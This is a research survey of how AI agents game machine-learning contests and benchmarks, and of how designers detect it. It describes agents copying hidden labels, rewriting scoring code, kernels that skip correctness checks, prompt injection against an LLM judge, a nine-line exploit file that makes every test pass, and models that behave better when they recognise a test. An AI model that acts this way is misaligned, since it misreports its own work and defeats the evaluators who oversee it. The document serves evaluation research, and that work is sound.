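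Adjusting a model to a new share of positives is standard and useful, but in real use, without a leaderboard, Quora would have to estimate the share by having people check a sample of pairs. Organisers can remove the advantage of probing by publishing the share or by scoring with AUC, which depends only on the order of the predictions and so doesn't change when all their odds are multiplied by the same number.

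Entrants can also add recovered public labels to their training data, which is especially valuable when the test examples come from a different population. In the contest to classify the brain activity of seven test subjects, labels for part of a person's recordings could have helped entrants classify the rest. Some entrants may also have aims other than the prize. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* mentions discouraging rivals from making a final submission, and Whitehill notes that even a temporary high rank might impress an employer.

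### Probing by automated agents

AI agents can write and run an attack like Whitehill's with far less effort than a person can, and a research agent may query a scoring program hundreds of times in a day. Agents can also overfit without attempting an attack. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a task in which every label was a coin flip, so no model without access to the labels could be expected to beat 50% on new data. Seven agents had to raise their score on a public test set, and the researchers then scored the results on hidden labels.

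The smallest version of the task had 20 public test examples. An agent that tried 50 unrelated models on them could expect the best to score about 75% by luck. With the 20,000 examples in the largest version, the best of 50 would score about 50.8%. An agent that reports its best public score on a small test set can therefore greatly overstate its accuracy without trying to cheat.

Two language models acting as judges classified an average of 16.3% of the coin-flip runs as cheating, compared with 57.1% across all three tasks in the benchmark. The 16.3% figure is uncertain, because one judge flagged 11.7% of the runs and the other 21.0%. It probably also understates how often agents used the labels. The labels were in the agents' files, but the instructions allowed agents to use them only through the scoring program. Agents often read them directly to compare models, and the judges did not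 count this as cheating unless the final model depended on it.

*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 34 tasks, most of them from Kaggle, with a simulated user who repeatedly asked for a higher public score. The agents exploited the public labels in 403 of 1,326 runs. The labels were again in the agents' files, so most of the exploits were cruder than probing. Agents copied the labels or trained on them. In only about a tenth of the exploitative rounds, they tuned a model's settings to the public set, as a Kaggle entrant might. These results are more informative about agents' willingness to exploit a public score than about whether they would decode hidden labels.

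In their main experiments, Bertran and colleagues gave agents no access to the labels and told them to try a range of approaches. The models these agents built still performed well when other agents rebuilt them from descriptions of at most 64 tokens, which are too short to contain many labels. When the researchers instead gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

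Leaderboards for language models may be easier to attack than Kaggle's, because they often report a separate score for each task. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) adapts the boosting attack to four such benchmarks. The adapted attack submits random rules for sending each question to one of two good models, instead of random labels, and then combines the most successful rules by majority vote.

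They compared two restricted leaderboards. One revealed a score only when a submission set a new overall record, much as the Ladder does. The other revealed a submission's task scores unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. The table gives the share of trials in which the attacker came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones.

| Benchmark | Overall records only | Task scores |
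|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM | 61.2% | 100.0% |

With several scores, a submission can be the best in many different ways, so the leaderboard reveals far more than it would with one score. Allouah and Duchi prove that the number of scores needed to lose the Ladder's advantage grows only logarithmically with the number of submissions.

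The attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks. At Kaggle's limit of five submissions a day, 32,768 would take about 18 years. A developer who can run a public benchmark privately has no such limit, but Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

Some newer contests ask for an agent instead of a list of predictions. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes one in which entrants may submit a software-repair agent once a day, and the public leaderboard shows the share of 58 hidden tasks that the agent solved. Entrants can't assign chosen probabilities to particular answers, so the log-loss attack is impossible. Luck still affects scores, because the same agent's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 1.5 tasks. A team that submitted one unchanged agent every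 day for a month could expect its best score to be about three tasks, or five percentage points, above its average.

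## AI agents in machine-learning contests and code-speed tasks

OpenAI's researchers built *MLE-bench* to measure how well AI agents do the work of a machine-learning engineer. They started from 5,673 completed Kaggle contests, discarded those organised by ordinary users, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. An agent receives a contest's description and data, then normally has 24 hours and one graphics processor (GPU) to produce a file of predictions.

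The researchers rated 22 of the contests as low in complexity, meaning that an experienced engineer could write a sensible solution in under two hours. They rated 38 as medium and 15, which would take more than ten hours, as high. The 22 low-complexity contests form a version called Lite, which is cheaper to run.

Kaggle often keeps a contest's test labels secret even after the contest ends. For those contests, the researchers made a new test set, usually from 10% of the public training data. They score an agent's predictions on it and check where that score would have ranked on the original private leaderboard. Medals follow Kaggle's rules. In a contest with 2,000 teams, the top 200 earn at least a bronze, the top 100 at least a silver and the top 14 a gold. In a contest with fewer than 250 teams, the top 40% earn at least a bronze.

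The main result is the share of attempts that win any medal, so it cannot exceed 100%. When the benchmark launched in October 2024, the best agent won medals in 16.9% of attempts. It combined OpenAI's o1-preview model with AIDE, a program that repeatedly asks a model to improve its solution.

Awarding medals by rank makes small differences in score look large. In a contest to spot cactuses in aerial photographs, 150 teams have a perfect score of 1, so only a perfect score wins gold. *MLE-World* (2026) reports that a submission scoring 0.99996 in this contest beats nearly 88% of the field but gets no medal. *MLE-World* therefore ranks agents by the share of human entries they beat.

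### Memorised solutions and copied notebooks

The winners of old Kaggle contests often published their solutions, and many of these are probably in language models' training data. MLE-bench's rules forbid agents to look up solutions online or to write predictions from memory. The researchers had GPT-4o search the agents' logs for violations, and they ran a plagiarism detector that compared each agent's code with the top 50 public notebooks for the contest. Similarity above 60% disqualified a submission. They found no violations, and no plagiarism in medal-winning submissions.

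Copied code is easier to detect than a remembered idea, so the researchers ran two further checks on GPT-4o. They first measured how well it predicted the text of each contest's web page and five most popular discussion posts, since models usually predict text better if they have trained on it. GPT-4o did no better on the contests whose text it predicted best. The researchers also rewrote all 75 descriptions to disguise which contest each came from. The medal rate was 8.4% with the disguised descriptions and 8.5% with the originals.

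These checks are reassuring about GPT-4o, but given the margins of error, the second could easily have missed a difference of two percentage points, or about a quarter of GPT-4o's medals. Rewriting a contest's description also leaves its data unchanged, so a model might still recognise the contest from its column names.

The checks provide little evidence about newer models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes audits of another benchmark in which an agent, in 23% of its attempts, stated hidden test requirements that nobody had given it. Its predecessor never did. The agent kept following the requirements even after the auditors changed the task to contradict them.

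### Easier test sets and leaks

A rebuilt test set can be easier than the original. In a contest to recognise spoken words, the test recordings should come from people who do not appear in the training data. According to the *MLE-bench* project page, the rebuilt version does not keep the speakers separate, so a model may do better because it has learned a particular person's voice.

The researchers had checked the new test sets by scoring each contest's sample submission on the old and new versions. A sample submission is usually a placeholder, such as the same guess for every row. Its score would reveal a change in the mix of labels but would be the same whether or not the speakers overlapped.

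The new test set can also put agents at a disadvantage, because it takes away a tenth of their training data. But agents can use methods that did not exist when the humans competed. A medal therefore means that an agent's score would have won one in the original contest, but it doesn't show that the agent did equally good work under the same conditions.

Four of the 75 contests also contain leaks like those described in the Kaggle sections, in which a stray file or column gives away most or all of the answers. Exploiting all four could raise an agent's medal rate by at most 5.3 percentage points. More broadly, the rebuilt test rows come from files that anyone can download, with labels, from Kaggle. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, patched several flaws in MLE-bench but found that an agent with internet access could still recover every test label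 this way.

### More attempts

Giving an agent several attempts and counting the best one raises its medal rate sharply. The researchers estimated this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts wins a medal. If an agent makes n attempts at a contest and c of them win medals, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. An agent that wins a medal in 2 of 16 attempts has a pass@1 of 12.5% and a pass@8 of 77%. Over all 75 contests, o1-preview's rate doubled from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o with six attempts matched o1-preview with one.

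Extra attempts can matter much less for a stronger agent. *ScienceFlow* (2026) describes an agent that won medals in an average of 70.2% of attempts over three runs. Its records contain at least one medal for 54 of the 75 contests, or 72%. The agent succeeded in nearly the same contests each time, so luck between runs had little effect. However, each run already includes many internal attempts, from which the agent chooses one to submit.

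### Choosing the submission by its test score

Human entrants choose their final submission without seeing its private score. An agent should do the same, normally by testing its candidates on labelled data it has set aside from training. These validation scores predict private scores imperfectly, so an agent often doesn't submit its best candidate. When the researchers gave GPT-4o 100 hours and graded its current choice every hour, its medal count sometimes fell.

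The effect grows with the number of candidates. Suppose their test scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.6 with their validation scores. The table shows how many standard deviations above average the chosen candidate's test score would be.

| Candidates | Chosen by validation score | Chosen by test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 1.16 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 1.12 | 1.87 | 0.75 |
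| 100 | 1.50 | 2.51 | 1.00 |

Some of this gap is skill that the agent fails to use because its validation scores are misleading. The rest is luck on the particular test rows and would not carry over to new data.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, cite earlier experiments in which choosing among candidates by test score raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. They suspected that much of the problem was noise. Agents had calculated their own validation scores, sometimes with bugs, and each candidate could use a different split of the data, so a mediocre model with a lucky split could look like the best.

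AIRA2, an agent from Hambardzumyan and colleagues, splits the labelled data the same way for every candidate: 80% for training, 10% for scoring by a separate program, and 10% only for choosing the final submission. The agent sees the scores but not the labels used to compute them. On 30 machine-learning contests, it beat an average of 81.5% of human entries after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72, so a longer search did not make its choices worse. The researchers conclude that the overfitting reported in earlier work came from noisy evaluation rather than from agents memorising the validation data.

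Telling agents to validate more carefully appears to help less. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) added strict validation guidelines to an agent's instructions. The agent chose slightly better submissions, but the best ones available to it got worse. The paper suggests, but did not test, that the gap depends on the number of different validation methods the candidates use, not the number of candidates. If that is right, a single shared split would remove much of the gap in the table above.

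### The leaderboard in late 2026

OpenAI paused submissions to the official leaderboard in April 2026, but developers have continued to publish results in their own papers. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) has the fullest recent comparison, which leaves out entries that used feedback from the test set. *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha et al., 2026) reports the highest medal rate, 80.0%, along with its own test of Anthropic's Claude Code. The table combines these results with one result that OpenAI moved off the main leaderboard.

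| Agent | Main model | Hours per contest | Medal rate | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praxist | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24, a few 36 | 80.0% | Best graded attempt per contest |
| Disarray | Four models | 24 | 77.8% | Used test-set feedback |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48 | 76.0% | One run, double the usual time |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 24, a few 36 | 73.3% | One run |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24 | 70.7% | One run |
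| AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 70.7% | |
| ScienceFlow | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24 | 70.2% | |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 65.3% | |

Progress since 2024 has clearly been fast, although newer agents also use better hardware than the original ones did. The ranking of the top agents is much less certain. Pro² Agent won four more medals with an extra 24 hours, but it ran only once under each time limit. None of these agents used the strongest models of late 2026.

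Praxist's figure is hard to compare with the others. For each contest, Li and colleagues report the highest-scoring officially graded attempt that passed their integrity checks, so they appear to have chosen it by its test score. Choosing attempts this way added 9 to 13 points in the earlier experiments, more than Praxist's 6.7-point lead over Claude Code. The selection method alone could therefore account for the lead, unless Claude Code's results had the same advantage. Li and colleagues decline to rank Praxist against the official leaderboard, whose entries follow different conventions.

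They checked for contamination and rejected 90,423 attempts. In nine contests, they replaced the whole family of solutions behind the best result with a clean one, which lowered the medal in four of those contests.

### Disputed entries

An agent can use test scores to guide its search as well as to choose its final submission. In February 2026, hundredwz (2026), a member of the team behind the LoongFlow agent, submitted a medal rate of 62.7% in *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*. Another user, AtrixTang, objected that the agent graded every candidate against the private test answers and used the scores to decide which candidates to develop further. AtrixTang considered this equivalent to training on the test set and proposed a separate leaderboard for such entries.

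OpenAI's maintainer accepted the entry at first. OpenAI later moved LoongFlow and Disarray to a second table. Only Disarray's developers had volunteered that they used test feedback; LoongFlow's use was visible because its code was public. Agents with secret code stayed on the main leaderboard, so the policy gave developers a reason to disclose less.

A commenter then reported that the published code of a third agent, FM Agent, also used test scores to guide its search, although the team had said that the agent relied only on a separate validation set. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports a medal rate of 43.6% for the first version. Chen, Peng and colleagues' comparison still lists a later version, Famou-Agent 2.0, at 64.4%.

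The dispute over Cobra Agent, made by the company Dalpha, concerns memory rather than test feedback. BenMyoung's submission, *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, would have been the top result. It included medals in AI4Code, a contest to put the shuffled parts of a programming notebook back in order. Cobra Agent scored 0.855 to 0.861, above the bronze threshold of 0.853. No other agent on the leaderboard had scored more than 0.836.

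Another user compared the published code with the solution that won the original contest in 2022 and found six design features in common. The user did not allege cheating, since a language model could have learned the design from public Kaggle posts. Answering earlier questions, Dalpha said its agent did not search the web and never saw test scores, but it declined to publish the agent's logs. The entry's status remained unresolved after OpenAI paused submissions.

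Li and colleagues reported that Claude Code scored 0.861 in the same contest, which makes Cobra Agent's score look less extraordinary. Their results do not show whether either agent worked out its method or remembered it. That distinction may not matter to an employer who wants a working model, but it matters for predicting how an agent would do on a problem that nobody has solved before.

In *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, warlockee (May 2026) claimed that an agent called Orze won medals in 20 of the 22 Lite contests. The list includes a gold medal from a contest outside the official 22 and omits an official one in which Orze won no medal, a result warlockee blames on a faulty grader. On the official list, the result would be 19 out of 22, or 86.4%.

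### Speed-ups that skipped the work

In some benchmarks, an agent has to make a program run faster, and its score is the speed-up, the old running time divided by the new one. Cutting the time from 10 milliseconds to 5 scores 2. The formula sets no maximum, since the score keeps growing as the new time approaches zero. But a processor can do only so many calculations per second, so a very large speed-up often means that the program skips some of the work.

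In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. The system used language models to rewrite code from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, as CUDA kernels, small programs that run directly on Nvidia's GPUs. It used evolutionary search, generating many versions of the code, testing them and building on the best. Sakana claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

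A test of a kernel has to check that its output is correct and measure how long it takes to run. Within days, a reader with the username main_horse tested some of the kernels and found that the system had cheated by exploiting a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory. In a number of cases, this flaw let a kernel avoid the correctness check. Such a kernel can be very fast because it does not have to calculate the right answer. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, compared this to the system marking its own homework.

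Sakana admitted the flaw and apologised in a statement reproduced in *AI CUDA Engineer*. The company had also found that the system could exploit other weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. It strengthened its evaluation code and promised to revise the paper and its results. It later released robust-kbench, a benchmark that tests whether kernels are correct and fast under a wider range of conditions.

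Some of the kernels were legitimate, but a few false speed-ups can dominate an average, as the single exploited run did in the earlier profit example.

Later agents have found similar shortcuts in ordinary software. In the GSO benchmark, agents try to speed up real programs. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports a growing number of cases in which leading models exploited GSO's evaluation code instead of making the program faster. The models cheated even though the tasks, while difficult, could be solved honestly.

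### METR's count of reward hacking

Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* defines it as improving an easily computed measure of success while the real objective stays the same or gets worse. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the testing organisation METR, describes models that changed the scoring code or found the stored answer that the scorer used to check their work.

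OpenAI's o3 reward-hacked in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended research-engineering tasks. METR had tested the tasks on people and AI agents beforehand to make the instructions clear and cheating difficult. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* identifies the easiest task to hack as one in which an agent has to make a program that trains a language model run faster.

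METR counted the hacked runs as failures. This keeps false successes out of the score but can underestimate a model that would have solved the task honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting hacked runs as successes can distort the result far more, as METR's two time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

Newer studies report figures for similar work, but each counts something different. *Chasing the Public Score*, a 2026 study in which a simulated user kept demanding higher scores, found that coding agents exploited public labels in 30.4% of runs, which coincidentally matches o3's figure. In Li and colleagues' test of Claude Code on MLE-bench, five of 75 contests had no accepted score after a screen for severe cheating, so cheating left at most 6.7% of contests without a score. Praxist's best solutions came from contaminated families in nine contests, or 12%. These differences reflect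 the tasks and the strictness of the checks as much as the models, so they do not show whether reward hacking has become more or less common.

### Perfect marks from a language-model judge

Some contests use a language model to judge answers, which creates another way to score without doing the task. AIcrowd, a website similar to Kaggle, ran one contest with Meta in which an entry reached 100% accuracy on the public leaderboard. An entrant called tereka asked on the forum whether the answers had leaked.

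The organisers replied that the cause was prompt injection, in which an answer contains text that the judge treats as an instruction instead of grading it. The judge can then mark a wrong answer as correct. The organisers discussed clearer rules and technical defences with Meta and said they would inspect all the code before announcing the winners.

The perfect score made this exploit easy to spot. An entrant who used the same trick on one answer in twenty would have gained up to five percentage points and attracted much less attention. The winners of the pet-adoption contest similarly used only some of their stolen answers. Keeping the correct answers secret would not have prevented this exploit, because the trick worked without them.

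### How agents differ from human contestants

AI agents can make far more attempts than people. Praxist's developers rejected about 1,200 attempts per contest, and a Kaggle entrant limited to five submissions a day would need eight months to make that many. More attempts make it more likely that an agent will trigger a rare scoring flaw by accident. If one attempt in a thousand triggers the flaw, the chance of triggering it at least once is about 10% in 100 attempts and about 70% in 1,200.

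Agents also often work much closer to the scoring system. Kaggle scores predictions on its own computers, so an entrant usually sees only the result. An agent in a coding test may run on the same machine as the scorer and be able to read the scorer's code, which can be a normal part of working out what the task requires. Error messages can also reveal too much. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), which tested agents on recordings of Quran recitation, found that its failure reports had shown agents the expected answers. The researchers removed these answers before a second experiment.

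An automated system can exploit a flaw without intending to, whereas people who copy stolen answers into their code generally know what they are doing. An evolutionary search keeps the highest-scoring program, whether that program is faster or only evades the check. A model may reproduce a winning Kaggle solution from its training data without recognising the source. LoongFlow used test scores because its developers had built it to do so.

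The score is wrong whether or not the cheating was intentional, but intent affects what an evaluator should expect next. If a search found a flaw by accident, fixing the flaw is enough to stop the exploit. A model that knowingly cheats may look for another flaw, and it may cheat less when it believes someone is testing it.

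## How designers find exploits

A final balance or speed-up looks the same however the agent obtained it, so designers need other evidence to find exploits. They can read the agent's traces, compare the score with a second measure, or break the score down by source. They can also fix a suspected flaw and rerun the agent, try to exploit the environment themselves, or plant a shortcut and count how many agents take it.

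### Reading the traces

The most direct method is to read what the agent did, which is how researchers discovered the hallucinated Oracle in NetHack. But a single Vending-Bench run can produce 100 million tokens, so evaluators increasingly have a language model judge the traces.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) used a strict judge to examine 3,810 runs that had received full credit on five agent benchmarks. The judge reports a reward hack only if the trace shows that the agent bypassed the evaluation or misrepresented its work, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected the grade or was meant to. The judge can skip the requirement that the agent acted knowingly when the act is deceptive in itself. Runs that did not earn their credit but lack this evidence go into a separate category. They still indicate a flaw in the benchmark, but they are weak evidence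 about the model's honesty.

Judges make a fair number of mistakes. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) had two people check the decisions of four judges. The people agreed with 91% of the judges' positive findings, and the judges caught 86% of the cases the people marked positive. Some of those decisions were only about whether a model had openly described its hack. The two judges that decided whether a response was a hack agreed with the people in 48 of 60 comparisons.

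Hacks are harder to judge when tasks are ambiguous. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a reward-hacking benchmark for programming agents, the better of two judges missed one hack and raised no false alarms on clearly worded problems. On ambiguous problems, it missed two hacks and wrongly flagged two honest solutions, out of only ten cases it reported in total. Some agents tried to hack a task and still failed its visible tests, so examining only runs with full credit will miss those attempts.

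Reading traces works best when agents write down what they are doing. In the experiments by Prasad and colleagues, six of the seven agents each showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of their hacked runs. The seventh, Kimi K2.5, showed none in nearly half of its 34 hacked runs.

### Watching a second measure

Designers can also track a second measure that should rise with the intended skill but that the agent is not optimizing. If the score keeps climbing while the second measure stays flat, the agent may have found a shortcut. In NetHack, for example, designers can compare an agent's points with the dungeon depth it reaches or with BALROG's progression metric.

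In machine-learning tasks, the second measure is usually the score on hidden data. Prasad and colleagues compared agents' scores on a public test set with their scores on hidden examples. Accuracy was typically 25 percentage points lower on the hidden examples in runs that the judges marked as hacked, and half a point lower in the other runs. The size of the gap matters more than its direction, because 69% of the runs not marked as hacked also did at least slightly worse on the hidden data. The judges had seen the hidden scores before deciding, so this result does not independently confirm their verdicts.

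Held-out tests also take few resources to run. On clearly worded problems in *EvilGenie*, no outright hack passed all of them, so an evaluator could skip the judge for runs that did. This would miss heuristic solutions, which use a rule of thumb that happens to give the right answers.

A second measure won't reveal an exploit that raises both it and the score, such as a leak that affects a whole Kaggle test file. It can also stop rising when there is no exploit, as when a NetHack hero gains strength on level 1 before going deeper.

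### Breaking the score into sources

An open-ended score is often a sum, so designers can trace each part of it to an event. Suppose an agent in a simulated shop earns an average profit of $16,000, and the shop's accounts show that $9,000 of it came from reselling goods that one supplier had given away. Because that supplier accounts for 56% of the profit, a designer can start by reading the agent's emails with that supplier.

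The same breakdown by run shows whether a single run that was lucky or used an exploit accounts for most of an average. A breakdown by event shows what kind of play earned the points. For example, little of the Qwen model's NetHack score came from depth when the model used single commands.

Breaking results down by task reveals only some flaws. According to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, most flaws in ten agent benchmarks affected either a single task or every task. A flaw in one task can stand out as an unusually high result, but a flaw shared by all of them looks like general ability. Fake supplier quotes would be similarly hard to spot because they make every product a little more profitable. A large share of profit from one source doesn't prove there is an exploit, since a good shopkeeper may also make most of the profit from one popular product.

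### Closing the flaw and running again

Once designers suspect a particular flaw, they can close it and rerun the same agent. In the shop example, they might forbid suppliers to sell below cost. The simplest estimate of the exploited share is

exploited share = (score with the flaw − score without it) / score with the flaw

If the agent traded exactly as before but without the free goods, it would earn $7,000, and the formula would give the correct share, $9,000 out of $16,000. But an agent that can adapt will probably do something else with its time.

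| Behaviour after the flaw is closed | New profit | Drop | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades exactly as before | $7,000 | $9,000 | 56% |
| Spends the freed time on honest trade | $10,000 | $6,000 | 38% |
| Wastes time asking for free goods | $5,000 | $11,000 | 69% |
| Finds another flaw worth $5,000 | $12,000 | $4,000 | 25% |

The 38% in the second row measures how much the flaw raised the score above what the agent could have earned without exploiting it, while 56% is the share of the original profit that came through the flaw. The last two rows are misleading on both measures, and only the traces from the rerun can show which row applies.

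The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* notes that the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the software's stored history. Counting all of those as failures would reduce the score to about 61%, but the corrected score was 76.2%, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks without copying.

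Random variation between runs adds further uncertainty. If single runs in the shop vary as much as estimated earlier for Vending-Bench, with a standard deviation of about $2,640, a $6,000 drop measured with five runs of each version would be uncertain by more than $3,000 either way.

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) define the "Mislead gap" as the difference between an agent's score with a shortcut and an honest score on the same task. The honest score comes from a rerun, a version of the task without the shortcut, or another defensible honest result. In the pairs they compared, the shortcut added between 0.45 and 1.00 to the score, and full credit was 1.0 on at least one of these tasks. These gaps suggest that the agents would often have earned little without the shortcut, but the researchers drew the pairs from cases where they already had evidence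 of an exploit.

Designers who do not yet know what the flaw is can change hidden details instead. They could randomly renumber the patients in the hospital contest described earlier, or give the products in a shop new reference prices. An honest agent has to learn the new values but should do about as well as before, while an agent that relied on memorised values should do much worse. This test misses exploits that work whatever the values are, such as talking a supplier into giving goods away.

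### Attacking the environment before release

Designers can search for flaws deliberately, either by asking people to look for them or by building an agent solely to get a high score without doing the task. The profit-trained negotiator described earlier exploited its trading partners in much the same way.

BenchJack, the system presented in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, uses a coding agent for this work. It proceeds in three stages:

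1. It studies the benchmark's code and maps the places where the scoring program handles anything the agent under test could change.
2. It searches for eight known kinds of flaw, such as answers left within the agent's reach or a scorer that shares a machine with the agent.
3. It writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official program, using only information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

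BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. The researchers had built one such exploit by hand for SWE-bench, which restores its own test files before it checks an agent's repair but leaves any other files the agent has added. The exploit adds a nine-line settings file that the testing software loads automatically and that changes every test result to a pass.

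The researchers then had another agent repair the benchmarks. Almost all of the original exploits stopped working, but when BenchJack attacked again, only four of the repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. Rerunning only the original exploits would have made the repairs look much more effective than they were. The researchers think the benchmarks that ran the agent and the scorer in the same process need a new design.

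Having an agent attack a benchmark shows which exploits are possible, but not how often ordinary agents use them. The method works best on benchmarks with a maximum score, where getting full marks for no work clearly shows that the attack succeeded. In a simulated shop, where profit has no cap, reaching $100,000 doesn't rule out another flaw that would yield ten times as much. A search for weaknesses in scoring code may also miss degenerate play such as farming in NetHack, where the code works as intended.

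People can catch errors that take judgement to recognise. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes a review of ten agent benchmarks. On WebArena, which tests agents on websites, an agent had to work out how long a route would take. It answered "45 + 8 minutes" and the benchmark marked it correct, although the right answer was 63 minutes. But manual review is slow, and designers have to repeat it after every revision. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* offers a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions to guide it. Designers could also pay outsiders for each new exploit they report, which would give people who find a flaw a reason not to keep it for their own entries.

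Audits of agent benchmarks report very different flaw rates, largely because they count different things.

| Audit | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* | Tasks that a purpose-built exploit could pass | Nearly all, on 9 of 10 benchmarks |
| Shao and colleagues | Traces with evidence of a shortcut and its use | 67.0% on Frontier Science |
| Shao and colleagues | Tasks with such evidence | 66.7% on AutoLab |
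| Hamin and Edelman | Logs in which a model succeeded by cheating | At least 4.8% on one cybersecurity benchmark |

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks and chose to highlight these two benchmarks, so the figures are probably not typical of the other 13. NIST has called on evaluators to standardise how they find and prevent cheating, which would make rates like these easier to compare.

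### Planting a shortcut

Designers can also put a flaw into a task on purpose and count how many agents exploit it. Because they know what the flaw is, they can recognise its use more easily than in a benchmark with unknown flaws.

Prasad and colleagues planted shortcuts in three machine-learning tasks. One was the coin-flip task described earlier. In another, each row of data carried an identifier, which might stand for a customer, and all rows with the same identifier shared a hidden offset:

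result = part predictable from the features + customer's offset + noise

The public test set contained the same customers as the training data, so an agent could average a customer's known results. The hidden test set contained new customers, for whom this was useless. In the third task, each public test row had near-copies in the training data, and an agent could copy their answers. The judges found hacking in 82.5% of runs on the customer task and 72.5% on the near-copy task.

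The researchers ran each task with two sets of instructions. In one, they asked the agent only to raise its public score. In the other, they also warned it against shortcuts, including repeated identifiers and duplicated rows.

| Agent | Hacked runs, no warning | Hacked runs, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
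| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| Average | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The figures with the warning are better evidence of misconduct. Without the warning, an agent had no clear reason to expect new customers, and a company can properly use each customer's past results to forecast sales to its regular customers. Agents that still used this shortcut after the instructions ruled it out had less excuse.

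Kimi K2.5's low hacking rate is partly due to inactivity. It logged no experiments in 99 of 178 judged runs, and it hacked in 46.8% of the rest. Counting how often agents use planted shortcuts can therefore make a weak agent look honest. It also misses flaws that the designers didn't think to plant.

### When the agent recognises the test

Designers also learn less from a planted shortcut if the agent recognises it as bait. The November 2026 experiment by peralice, described earlier, suggests how much this can matter. In one environment with an obvious shortcut, adding one sentence about a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

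Peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days. The runs were expensive, so peralice tested just one change of wording, the one that had seemed most telling in earlier work. The environment was also unlike ordinary tasks. Peralice originally described Fable 5.2 as paranoid in the title but later became unsure of that description. The sentence may instead have revealed what the test was about, leading the model to conclude that good behaviour was the real task. However, the same sentence hardly changed Fable 5.1's behaviour.

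Peralice also gave Fable 5.2 a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0 with flaws that nobody had planted, and raised the target so that honest work would not easily reach it. The model moved work outside the timed part of the program and tailored its solution to the test examples. Peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Claude Opus 5.5, although it cheated only about a third as often on a set of tests with planted flaws.

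This makes planted shortcuts a poor way to compare models that differ in how well they recognise tests. The two Fable models were 23 percentage points apart without the added sentence and 46 points apart with it. Designers can run every planted test with and without such a sentence to see how sensitive a model is to it. A low rate in both versions is only weak reassurance, because a model may recognise an obvious trap without being told. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that METR raised this concern when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

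If a model behaves honestly because it recognises a test, its score on that test is sound, and a judge who reads the trace and finds no cheating is right. But the model may behave differently in ordinary use. Evaluators also cannot count on a model to mention that it suspects a test. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, researchers who examined the internal workings of one of Anthropic's Mythos models found that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without any sign of this in its written reasoning.

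Anthropic now looks for such recognition directly. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which investigators used tools that read a model's internal states. They connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made in 43% of the transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Peralice's experiment measured this effect, but only in one environment.

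### False alarms

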